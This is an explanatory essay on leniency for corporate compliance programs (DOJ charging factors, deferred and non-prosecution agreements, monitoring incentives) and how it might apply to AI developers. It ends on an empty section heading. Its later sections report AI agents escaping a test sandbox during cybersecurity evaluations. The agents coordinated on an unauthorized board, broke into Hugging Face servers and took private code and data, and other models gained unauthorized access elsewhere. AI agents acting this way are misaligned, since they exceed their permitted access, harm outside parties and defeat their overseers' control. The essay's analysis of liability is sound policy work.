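# Leniency for corporate compliance, and whether it could make AI developers safer

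## How companies are prosecuted and how compliance can reduce the punishment

In the United States and several other countries, a company that has committed a crime can receive a lighter punishment, or avoid charges, if it has a working compliance program or agrees to build one. A compliance program is a company's internal rules, staff, training, checks and reporting channels meant to prevent and detect breaches of law. Compliance credit is any reduction in charges or punishment that a company earns this way. In the US federal system, Department of Justice prosecutors give most of this credit when they decide whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. Judges can give more when they set a fine. Governments could offer a similar bargain to developers of advanced AI, whose internal testing and security outsiders rarely see.

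### Liability for an employee's crime

A company has no mind to form criminal intent and no body to imprison, and under the older common law it could not commit a crime. According to the legal teaching site Open Casebook, American legislatures began regulating business through criminal fines in the 19th century, and some of their statutes explicitly covered corporations. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld one such statute in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*. The Court borrowed a rule from civil law, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), which makes an employer responsible for what its employees do in the course of their work.

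The U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, which federal prosecutors follow, set out the modern test. The employee must have acted within the scope of his or her duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. Neither requirement is hard to prove. In a 1985 case, *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories*, the company argued that the employee at fault had acted only out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that his advancement depended on the company doing well. The company also does not have to profit, as long as the employee meant it to.

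A company can also be liable for an act it forbade. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corp.* (1972), a purchasing agent at one hotel threatened a supplier with a boycott unless it paid dues to a local marketing association, although his superiors had expressly told him not to. The appeals court still held the company liable under antitrust law, because instructions do not clear a company unless it enforces them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks". Under many state codes, however, a company's guilt can depend on misconduct by senior managers, so a junior employee's crime is not always enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*.

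A company thus cannot defend itself under federal law by showing that it had a good compliance program. Liability is so broad that any large employer risks committing a crime through someone on its staff, and what happens next depends heavily on prosecutors' discretion. A court can fine a convicted company, put it on probation, confiscate its property and order it to repay victims. Government agencies can also bar it from public contracts.

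### Where compliance can count

Suppose a company that makes hospital scanners forbids bribery and trains its sales staff every year. A regional sales manager who is behind on her target pays a foreign hospital official $50,000, disguised as a consultant's fee, and wins a $4 million order. She acted as part of her job and meant to bring in business for the company, so the company is guilty too. Six months later, an internal auditor notices that the consultant did no work. The company's compliance program can now affect the outcome at four points.

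The first is the decision to charge. The U.S. Department of Justice lists eleven factors for prosecutors to weigh, including the seriousness of the offense, management's involvement, the company's past record, and the harm that a prosecution would do to employees and shareholders who had no part in the crime. The list also includes the company's compliance program, which prosecutors assess both as it was at the time of the offense and as it is when they decide on charges. Another factor is voluntary self-disclosure, which means reporting one's own offense to the authorities promptly, before they know of it and without being obliged to. If the auditor's finding reaches the board and the board takes it to the government within weeks, prosecutors may choose a declination, a decision not to charge a company that they could have charged. *DPA Discounts*, Haugh and McCartney's study of settlements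 in foreign bribery cases, describes declinations as rare in corporate crime.

If prosecutors pursue the case, the company's compliance program and its conduct since the offense affect the form of the settlement. The harshest form is a guilty plea, in which the company admits the crime and accepts a conviction in return for a lower penalty. Two kinds of contract let it avoid the conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a charge in court but suspend it, and they drop it if the company meets the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), they file no charge so long as the company meets the terms. For the scanner maker, avoiding a conviction could be worth more than the fine, since a conviction might bar it from selling to public hospitals.

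Under either contract, the company usually pays a penalty, admits the facts and helps the investigation. Arlen and Kahan write in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* that it may also have to adopt a compliance program with features that no law requires, add particular people to its board or change how it does business. They cite a count of 157 agreements with public companies and their subsidiaries between 1997 and 2011, of which 91 contained compliance requirements. Prosecutors write these duties for one company after its offense, and they can punish a breach even if the company commits no new crime. Arlen and Kahan conclude that this turns prosecutors into something close to regulators of a single firm. Companies that sign these agreements tend to be large. Haugh and McCartney's figures show yearly averages of 38 agreements and 136 corporate convictions between 2012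 and 2021, but in 2021 the average agreement brought in about $142 million, compared with about $11 million for the average sentence outside these agreements.

Third, compliance can reduce the fine. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a judge starts from a base amount, which reflects the gain, the loss or the seriousness of the offense, and multiplies it according to a culpability score. An effective compliance program subtracts points from that score. Prosecutors use the same calculation as a starting point when they negotiate a penalty.

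Finally, a compliance program can affect how a company is supervised. Prosecutors can require a company to pay for a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks its reforms during an agreement and reports to the government. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to consider a monitor when a company's compliance program is untested, short of resources or only partly in place, and says that a company with a tested and effective program may not need one. Judges can also require a convicted company to set up a new program as a condition of probation. In *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, a thirty-year review for the US Sentencing Commission, Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022) found that courts had ordered about a fifth of the organizations sentenced since 2000 to set up a program.

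At all four points the company gains by appearing to have a good program, so it may be tempted to fake one. Paper compliance is a program that exists in documents and procedures but does not change what the company does. At the scanner maker it might consist of a yearly slide show that the sales staff click through, a rule on consultants' fees that nobody applies, and an audit report that the sales director leaves in his drawer. Prosecutors have to tell such a program from a real one, usually in an industry they do not know well. The Department advises them to ask specialist agencies, such as banking or environmental regulators, whether a program suits the company's industry.

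### How the tools arose

The idea of rewarding compliance at sentencing is fairly recent. In 1984 Congress created the US Sentencing Commission to make federal sentences more consistent, and a Senate report of the time criticized fines so small that business offenders could write them off as a cost of doing business. The Commission held its first hearing on the punishment of organizations in June 1986. According to Jackson and Grilli's *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, witnesses there discussed compliance programs only as something a court might impose on a convicted company, and nobody suggested that an existing program should reduce the punishment. That proposal came up in hearings after the Commission issued a discussion paper in 1988, and it became part of the guidelines for organizations that took effect on November 1, 1991.

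Under those guidelines, a company could lower its fine by having an effective compliance program, or by reporting the offense, cooperating or accepting responsibility. Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations that federal judges sentenced over thirty years received the reduction for an effective program. Programs may still have helped other companies, because prosecutors may have spared those with the best ones before any judge saw the case. The low number does suggest that any substantial leniency for a program comes from prosecutors rather than judges. The fall of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen did the most to shape how prosecutors make those decisions.

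Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001 in an accounting scandal. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) recounts the case against Andersen. Four days after Andersen's audit team learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, was looking into Enron, its staff began destroying Enron documents. They stopped only after the SEC subpoenaed the firm. Andersen's lawyers asked for a DPA and offered sweeping reforms, an outside monitor and discipline for those responsible. The talks failed mainly because Andersen would not admit wrongdoing as a firm and the two sides could not agree on how long it should remain open to prosecution. A grand jury indicted Andersen for obstruction of justice in March 2002, and a trial jury convicted it in June. By the end of August, it had closed its public auditing practice, and its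 US workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in May 2005, when little of the firm was left, because the trial judge had not told jurors that they must find consciousness of wrongdoing (Congressional Research Service, *Jury Instructions*, 2005).

Andersen had received leniency before. In 1996 it settled fraud charges over a failed real estate company through a deferred prosecution agreement that did not require it to admit wrongdoing. In 2001 the SEC fined it $7 million over its audits of another client, Waste Management, and suspended several partners from practice before the agency. The firm had promoted one of those partners to manage its global risk, and he devised the policy on keeping and destroying client records that became central to the Enron case. Brickey counts this history among the reasons prosecutors refused to settle again.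 Andersen is also an early example of a company that changed little after a settlement.

Many lawyers drew a different lesson, that an indictment alone can destroy a company and put thousands of innocent people out of work. Haugh and McCartney date the boom in DPAs and NPAs to the period after Andersen's fall. The evidence for the lesson is thin. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, searched a database of corporate convictions and found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. In the Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, the legal scholar Samuel Buell points out that BP and Siemens survived their convictions, while Andersen was already "gravely wounded" by its ties to Enron. But Markoff's result may leave out the companies most likely to collapse, because prosecutors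 may have chosen not to convict them. Andersen was also unusually exposed, since under SEC rules a felony conviction would bar it from auditing public companies unless the agency granted a waiver. The danger is probably real for businesses that depend on a license or on clients' trust, and much smaller for the rest.

In January 2003 Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson revised the Department's charging principles in *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, known as the Thompson memo (Thompson, 2003). He told prosecutors that they could consider immunity, amnesty or "pretrial diversion", the umbrella term for DPAs and NPAs, where they needed a company's cooperation and could not get it by other means. This encouraged such agreements, but the memo's main purpose was to make prosecutors test whether a company's cooperation was genuine and whether its controls were more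 than "mere paper programs". Thompson also warned that a crime committed despite a compliance program might suggest that management was not enforcing it. He described offering leniency in exchange for information, and compliance was only one of the nine factors he told prosecutors to consider.

Later officials issued their own versions until 2008, when the Department moved the principles into its manual for prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* (2008) was not named after an official, as earlier versions had been, partly because critics said such names implied that policy changed with every new appointment. Policy changes matter to a company deciding whether to spend money on compliance, since the reward may come years later and from different people.

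Other countries then adopted versions of the American model, often with a larger role for judges. An American NPA never goes before a court, and judges have little power over the terms of a DPA. The Crime and Courts Act 2013, which introduced DPAs in England and Wales, requires a judge to find that each agreement is in the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. France's Sapin II law of December 2016 lets a company settle a corruption case without admitting guilt if a judge approves the agreement. In 2020, Chinese prosecutors began piloting compliance non-prosecution, in which they do not prosecute a company that corrects itself and passes an evaluation.

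### Safety practice at an AI developer

Compliance programs exist to prevent acts that are already crimes, such as bribery and false accounting. Much of what makes an AI developer safe or unsafe is not so directly linked to a crime. Safety practice here means the work a developer does to keep its models from causing serious harm. It includes testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. A developer also has to contain its models during training and testing so that they cannot reach outside systems or tamper with the company's own. It needs security against theft, above all of a model's weights, the learned numbers that would let anyone who copied them run the model without its safeguards. When something goes wrong, staff have to report it internally, and the company has to tell the authorities or others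 at risk. Someone must also have the power to stop a release and be willing to use it, even when a competitor is about to launch.

Several developers have put their commitments on these matters into a safety framework, a set of published rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and for the safeguards required when those capabilities are found. Each part of a framework can be genuine or exist only on paper. A team can run a capability test with too little time or skill to find what it is looking for. A company can set up a channel for reporting incidents and then not act on the reports, or give a safety officer a veto that no one expects her to use. An outsider who reads only the framework would have trouble telling which parts are genuine, as would a prosecutor who read only the scanner maker's anti-bribery manual.

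To work at an AI developer, compliance credit would therefore have to apply to a legal liability serious enough that the company wants it reduced, and reward actual tests, controls and halted releases rather than descriptions of them. The incentives that prosecutors and courts have used on other companies might do both, or might mostly produce better documents. The outcome depends on how those incentives work and how companies have responded to them.

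## When leniency gives a company reason to police itself

Fining a company for every crime its staff commit gives it a reason to prevent them, but may also discourage it from looking for them. The checks that discourage crimes also expose the ones that happen anyway, so a company that watches its staff closely may pay more in fines than one that looks away. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified this flaw in the view that compliance credit is a gift to companies because a government that wants more effort can raise the fine. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, developed the point into a general argument for punishing companies less when they police themselves.

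### How monitoring can raise a company's fines

Arlen and Kraakman sort a company's precautions by whether they affect the chance that the authorities catch it. Preventive measures don't affect that chance. For example, the scanner maker could make bribery harder by requiring a second signature on consultants' fees, or less tempting by no longer tying its sales staff's pay to the quarter's orders. Policing measures, which include monitoring payments, investigating suspicious ones and reporting offenses to the government, make it more likely that an offense leads to punishment.

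Under strict liability, a company pays for an employee's offense however careful it was, and federal criminal law comes close to this rule. Preventive measures then benefit the company only if they reduce the fines it expects. Monitoring has two opposing effects on those fines. Staff who fear discovery commit fewer offenses, which Arlen and Kraakman call the deterrent effect. But the remaining offenses are more likely to reach the authorities, which they call the liability enhancement effect. When the second effect is larger, the company loses by monitoring even if the monitoring itself costs nothing.

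This can happen even if the company does not volunteer what it finds. Prosecutors who suspect an offense can subpoena its records, and a company cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination to withhold them. Employees may also talk, some for a bounty. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of Princeton Newport, a securities firm. Government investigators identified a possibly illegal trade from its trading records and later found evidence against the firm in its taped telephone calls.

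In one numerical example, five employees commit an offense if the company does not monitor, and the government detects one in five offenses, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the government detects half of the offenses, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine doubles the gap in expected fines and makes monitoring even less attractive. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* presents another model in which harsher punishment can backfire, because it narrows the range of monitoring that an enforcer can sustain.

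An AI developer could face a similar problem. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may lead the developer to fix the model, but it also creates a record that, after an accident, would show what the developer knew. A developer that never ran the test would have no such record, and would be better off unless the law treated failing to test as a fault in itself.

### A worked example

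Suppose the scanner maker is deciding whether to monitor its payments to consultants for a year, and that a bribery conviction would bring a fine of $100 million. Without monitoring, there is a 20% chance that someone pays a bribe during the year and, if someone does, a 10% chance that the authorities discover it. The chance of a fine is therefore 2%, and the expected fine, or the average over many such years, is $2 million.

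Monitoring halves the chance of a bribe to 10%, but it raises the chance of discovery to 50%, because there are now audit reports to subpoena and auditors who might talk. The chance of a fine is therefore 5%, and the expected fine is $5 million. Monitoring itself costs $0.5 million, which brings the company's expected cost to $5.5 million, compared with $2 million if it doesn't monitor. The company will therefore not monitor, even though monitoring would be worthwhile for society whenever a bribe does more than $5 million of harm.

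Compliance credit can reverse this. The company gains from monitoring only if its reduced expected fine plus the $0.5 million cost of monitoring is less than the $2 million it would expect to pay without monitoring. The credit must therefore cut the expected fine from $5 million to below $1.5 million, a reduction of more than 70%. With a 50% credit, the company would expect to pay $3 million in total if it monitored, $1 million more than if it didn't.

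A higher fine barely helps. If it rose tenfold to $1 billion, the company would still need a credit of more than 61%, and no fine could bring the threshold below 60%, because monitoring makes the company two and a half times as likely to pay. Better detection by the authorities helps much more. If they would discover 20% of bribes without the company's help, the expected fine for an unmonitored company would double to $4 million, and a credit above 30% would be enough. If they would discover more than 27.5%, the company would monitor without any credit.

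The right credit therefore depends on how much monitoring adds to what the authorities would find anyway. Arlen and Kraakman criticize the federal sentencing guidelines for varying the proportional reduction with the company's size and the wrongdoer's seniority, neither of which measures how much the company's policing improved detection.

### Reporting an offense, and making threats believable

Once the scanner maker's auditor has found a bribe, the company must make a separate choice between reporting it, and paying the reduced fine for certain, or staying silent and risking the full fine. With a 50% credit, reporting makes financial sense only if the government has at least a 50% chance of finding out on its own. Arlen and Kraakman use a 50% credit because the guidelines might cut a large company's fine only by half even if it reported the offense, cooperated and accepted responsibility.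 If the chance of outside discovery were 10%, the credit would have to reach 90%.

Employees can also work out that strict liability may discourage their company from policing them. Suppose a brokerage announces that it records and reviews its brokers' calls, but the brokers cannot see whether anyone listens. Under strict liability, the brokerage does best to make the announcement and skip the reviews, since listening costs money and may turn up offenses for which it must pay. Brokers who understand this will ignore the announcement. Arlen and Kraakman regard this lack of credibility as a further reason to reward policing. If the brokerage can earn a lower fine only by showing a court its tapes and its records of reviewing them, it has a reason to do the reviews even if the brokers doubt the announcement, and this gives them a reason to believe it. This works only if a court can tell afterwards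 whether the reviews took place, even though the brokers could not.

### When a paper program is cheaper

Suppose the scanner maker can also spend $0.1 million on a paper program, which consists of a manual, an online course and a hotline that nobody answers. The program changes neither the chance of a bribe nor the chance of discovery. The table compares the three choices when the credit is 80%.

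| | Cost of program | Chance of a bribe | Chance of discovery | Expected fine without credit | Total expected cost with 80% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | $0 | 20% | 10% | $2m | $2m |
| Real program | $0.5m | 10% | 50% | $5m | $1.5m |
| Paper program | $0.1m | 20% | 10% | $2m | $0.5m if evaluators always take it for real, $2.1m if they never do |

How often evaluators mistake a paper program for a real one is an empirical question. If they do so 37.5% of the time, the credit cuts the company's expected fine by 30%, from $2 million to $1.4 million. Adding the cost of the paper program brings the total to $1.5 million, the same as for a real program. Above 37.5%, the paper program is cheaper than the real one. It is cheaper than having no program if the error rate is above 6.25%.

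The example also assumes that evaluators always recognize a real program. If they recognize it only 90% of the time, the real program's expected total cost rises to $1.9 million, and a paper program is cheaper once it fools them more than 12.5% of the time. If they recognize a real program less than 87.5% of the time, having no program is cheaper than having a real one, so evaluators who are too suspicious can remove the company's financial reason to build a real program, just as evaluators who are too trusting can.

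A larger credit favors the real program. With a 90% credit, evaluators have to mistake the paper program for a real one 61% of the time for it to be cheaper. With a full release from the fine, that figure rises to 80%. The company with the real program is more likely to face a fine, so each extra point of credit is worth more to it. Better outside detection also favors the real program. If the authorities would discover 20% of bribes on their own and the credit stayed at 80%, evaluators would have to be fooled 81% of the time. A government that doubts its ability to judge compliance programs could therefore put its money into finding offenses, for example by paying whistleblowers.

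A legislature could also avoid judging programs by barring the use of a company's own findings against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some such privilege for environmental audits. In the example, a perfect privilege would hold the chance of discovery at 10% while monitoring still halved the chance of a bribe. The company would expect to pay $1 million in fines and $0.5 million for monitoring, and it would monitor even without credit. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that this would work in practice. The state privileges generally kept audit reports out of cases against guilty employees as well, so the employees had less to fear from an audit. If a law protected only the company, the company would have to trust officials to ignore what they had learned and build a case against it from other evidence.

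### How much of the fine should remain

Arlen and Kraakman argue against releasing companies with good programs from the fine entirely, even if a larger credit makes real programs more attractive. A court can check whether a company monitored its payments, but will struggle to judge whether the company's bonus scheme pushed sales staff toward bribery, or whether the company should have entered a corrupt market at all. A company that still pays something for each offense has to think about these questions itself.

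They therefore propose a reduced fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If each bribe does $40 million of harm and the authorities detect half of all bribes when the company monitors, the reduced fine should be $80 million, so that a bribe costs the company $40 million on average. Under the 80% credit in the example, a bribe costs it only $10 million on average, so it can disregard three quarters of the harm when it decides where to sell and how to pay its staff.

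A company with a real program that faces an $80 million fine would expect to pay $4.5 million a year, including the cost of the program. The program would be worthwhile only if the full fine for a company that does not monitor exceeded $225 million. The credit is then about 64%, less than in the original example, but the fines are much larger. A government can get both monitoring and restraint only if it is willing to impose very large fines and companies can pay them.

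### Managers who do not pay the fine

The example treats the company as a single person who pays for both the monitoring and the fine. In a large company, shareholders bear most of the fine while managers decide how much to monitor. With an 80% credit, the real program would save the scanner maker $0.5 million a year. But the sales director might lose several big orders and the bonus on them, and he may have retired by the time anyone discovers a bribe.

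Arlen and Kahan call this problem "policing agency costs", which arise when senior managers or directors benefit personally from wrongdoing or from weak checks on it. Employees often keep a promotion or bonus they won through an offense, even after it comes to light, because the company cannot tell who was responsible or chooses not to punish them. Arlen and Kahan cite a study by Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen, who found fewer crimes at publicly traded companies whose top managers owned more of the stock. This fits the explanation, although those companies may also differ in other ways.

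At a company with this problem, a larger credit may change little because the credit goes to the shareholders. Arlen and Kahan think prosecutors should write special compliance duties into settlements only with such companies. Those duties should fall on specific people who can expect to be held responsible for a breach, or move the responsibility for policing to outside directors or a corporate monitor. For other companies, they prefer general rules that are known in advance and backed by adequate fines. Pommey (2026) also finds that it matters who inside a firm bears a penalty. In the standard theory, how a regulator divides penalties for an accident among the people responsible doesn't affect how careful they are. Pommey shows that it can when some of them cannot afford to pay.

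People also obey the law for reasons other than the expected penalty. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that liability deters employees partly by expressing society's condemnation and so shaping what they regard as acceptable. This could make a compliance program more effective than it is in the example. But they conclude that liability has this effect only if the government detects offenses reliably.

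### Fines beyond what a company can pay

No fine can take more than a company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. He also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety, because most of the losses would fall on others.

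The problem is common among convicted companies. Arlen and Kraakman cite Mark Cohen's finding that 35.7% of the organizations convicted in federal court between 1984 and 1990 lacked the money to pay for the harm they had done. Most companies convicted in those years had only a few owners, so the figure probably overstates the problem for large corporations that commit ordinary business crimes. But even a large AI developer could cause losses many times its own value if its model helped someone start an epidemic.

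Compliance credit is also a weaker incentive when a company can't pay the full fine. If the scanner maker could pay only $50 million of its $100 million fine, it would need a credit above 90%, instead of 70%, before monitoring was worth paying for. In a catastrophe, the credit can be worthless. Suppose an accident would justify a fine of $10 billion, the developer is worth $1 billion, and a good compliance program earns 80% off. The reduced fine of $2 billion would still take everything the developer has.

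Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability. Suppose the same developer can spend $15 million on a precaution that reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%, preventing $1 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer does not buy the precaution, because lowering its chance of losing its $1 billion by one percentage point is worth only $10 million to it. Under negligence, the developer buys it, because doing so removes the whole 2% risk of liability, which is worth $20 million. If the precaution cost $25 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule.

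For catastrophic risks, this strengthens the case for fully releasing a company from liability in return for proper care. But Arlen and Kraakman's objection to full releases still applies. A developer that met the standard would have no financial reason to ask whether it should build the dangerous system at all. A court would also have to know what proper care is.

The government can also penalize a company for policing itself poorly before any harm occurs. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that where an offense would probably bankrupt a company, the government may need to inspect its monitoring periodically and fine it for any shortcomings. These fines can be small enough for the company to pay and frequent enough for it to notice. An AI developer would then face penalties for skipping a required safety test even if nothing went wrong.

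Insurance could also increase what a company can pay, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 who insures against the full $100,000 would spend seven tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to bear. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either requirement may improve decisions about risk, but may also shut out smaller companies that ought to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful otherwise. Like a prosecutor, an insurer that covered an AI developer would therefore need to distinguish a real compliance program from one that exists only on paper.

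### The option to breach a deferred prosecution agreement

The credit discussed so far is a reduced fine. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the company gets leniency at the start and must behave well for years in return, and it may later find that keeping its promise is no longer in its interest. *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Grenadier and Grenadier, 2024) treats this as an option in the financial sense, a right that its holder can choose whether to use. The company can meet the terms, or breach them and face the suspended charge.

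The option to break an agreement can be worth something to a company even when it expects a prosecution to cost more than the remaining terms, because the cost of a prosecution may change as witnesses disappear, courts reinterpret the law or new evidence surfaces. Suppose the remaining terms will cost $30 million and, on the day it signs, the company expects a prosecution to cost $50 million. If a year later a prosecution will cost either $90 million or $10 million, with equal chances, the company can keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second. It then pays $20 million on average instead of $30 million, so the option is worth $10 million. If the cost could only move to $60 million or $40 million, the company would never breach and the option would be worth nothing.

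Grenadier and Grenadier find that the option is most valuable in long agreements and where the outcome of a prosecution is very uncertain. A guilty plea gives the company no such option, so they argue that prosecutors must set higher penalties in a deferred prosecution agreement to offset the option's value. They add that people who compare the two kinds of settlement without allowing for this will wrongly conclude that the agreements are oppressive.

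Prosecutors can make the option less valuable through the terms they set. The law firm Katten's guide, *The Rise of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, notes that companies must admit the unlawful conduct and agree to suspend the deadline for bringing charges, so a prosecutor is almost certain to win a conviction after a breach. It remains uncertain how large the penalty would be and whether prosecutors would be willing to declare a breach.

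How much a company loses by keeping the agreement can also change. An AI developer that promised to hold back each new model until it passed certain safety tests might lose little by waiting while it was well ahead of its competitors, but a great deal when one of them was about to release a rival model. A penalty that seemed large enough when the developer signed could then be too small to stop it from breaking the agreement.

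## What an AI developer could be charged with or sued for

Compliance credit helps an AI developer only if the developer faces a penalty that the credit can reduce. As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have been criminally charged, or to have signed a DPA or an NPA, over the actions of its models. Several states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and some laws written for advanced AI now carry fines. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of how far these liabilities extend, because a person who did what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face criminal charges.

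### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use tools and take many steps without a person directing them. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards its public models have, and it relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on their tasks got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and looked for answers on other companies' systems.

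Between July 11 and July 13 the agents broke into part of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who investigated at OpenAI's offices, counts about 1,200 agents that traded messages on an unauthorized board and about 700 that joined the attack. During the attack one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI says no human directed the attack.

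A criminal case would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On June 27 staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of the July 5 response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

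OpenAI and the state of California give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Either way, OpenAI might have struggled to earn credit for voluntary self-disclosure, because Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement, as the legal news site Above the Law noted.

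### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The CFAA offense closest to this case is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization, or beyond one's authorization, and obtaining information from it.

Most of these elements are easy to meet. A "protected computer" includes practically any server connected to the internet. The agents had no authorization, because they got in using other people's credentials and previously unknown security flaws. Finding someone's password online does not give the finder permission to use it. The agents also obtained information, including private code and datasets.

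It is harder to say who accessed the computers. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose browser assistant could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store, and a lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the appeals court lifted the order because the law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person, so the assistant was not the one breaking the law. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reads the ruling as treating the user who directs an agent as the one accessing the website, at least where the traffic passes through the user's own computer.

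That reasoning helps OpenAI less than it helped Perplexity, because no outside customer sent the agents to Hugging Face. The agents were working on OpenAI's own tests in computing environments that OpenAI controlled, so a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI itself accessed the servers, using the agents as tools.

Intent is the main obstacle to prosecution. Under the Department of Justice's policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that the accused knew, when entering the computer, why the entry was not permitted. A company's criminal intent normally comes from an employee, under respondeat superior. No one at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or to have known they were there. The agents came closer to having the necessary knowledge, but they are not employees or legal persons, and no court has treated a model's reasoning as its developer's state of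 mind.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed to this gap in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the lengthy reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment containing the defendant's confession. Ohm also said that existing laws may provide some ways to hold developers responsible, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, proposed a simpler rule, "if you break it, you pay for it".

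Lawyers disagree about whether the intent requirement would protect a developer for long. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, who said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" under the present statute. He was unsure that amending it would help, since such laws are meant to apply regardless of the technology involved. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued that the first company whose agents broke into someone else's systems could say it had not known they might, but that after a second or third case a developer probably could not.

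Days after OpenAI's disclosure, its competitor Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorized access to the production systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Kajunju shows that a developer can now foresee such a break-in, but that is probably not enough for a conviction under the CFAA. A developer can know that agents sometimes escape and still not know that they are inside a particular company's servers without permission. Running a test despite that risk may be reckless, but even the CFAA offense that covers reckless damage requires the access itself to be intentional. Bailey's reading of the current statute therefore seems better. His view would be much harder to defend if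 staff had seen the agents inside Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and let the test continue.

Prosecutors could also try to show willful blindness, which Just Security, a site on national security law, describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. Courts require more than carelessness. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts they received but drew the wrong conclusions, so the available evidence suggests poor judgment more than deliberate avoidance.

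The intent requirement creates a more severe form of the monitoring problem that Arlen and Kraakman identified. A developer that watches its agents closely may learn that they are inside someone else's network, and could then be charged if it does not stop them. If its monitoring is poor, it never learns this and does not commit the offense, unless it deliberately kept itself ignorant. If prosecutors adopted Kajunju's view, each incident a developer recorded would also make the next one easier to prosecute. Compliance credit could offset this disincentive to monitor, but only for a developer that believed it could be charged.

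The CFAA also lets some victims sue for their losses, and Alston & Bird (2026) warn that developers could face both criminal and civil claims. Both require intentional access. On September 29 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is seeking a court order that forbids OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

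### Crimes that people at a developer could commit

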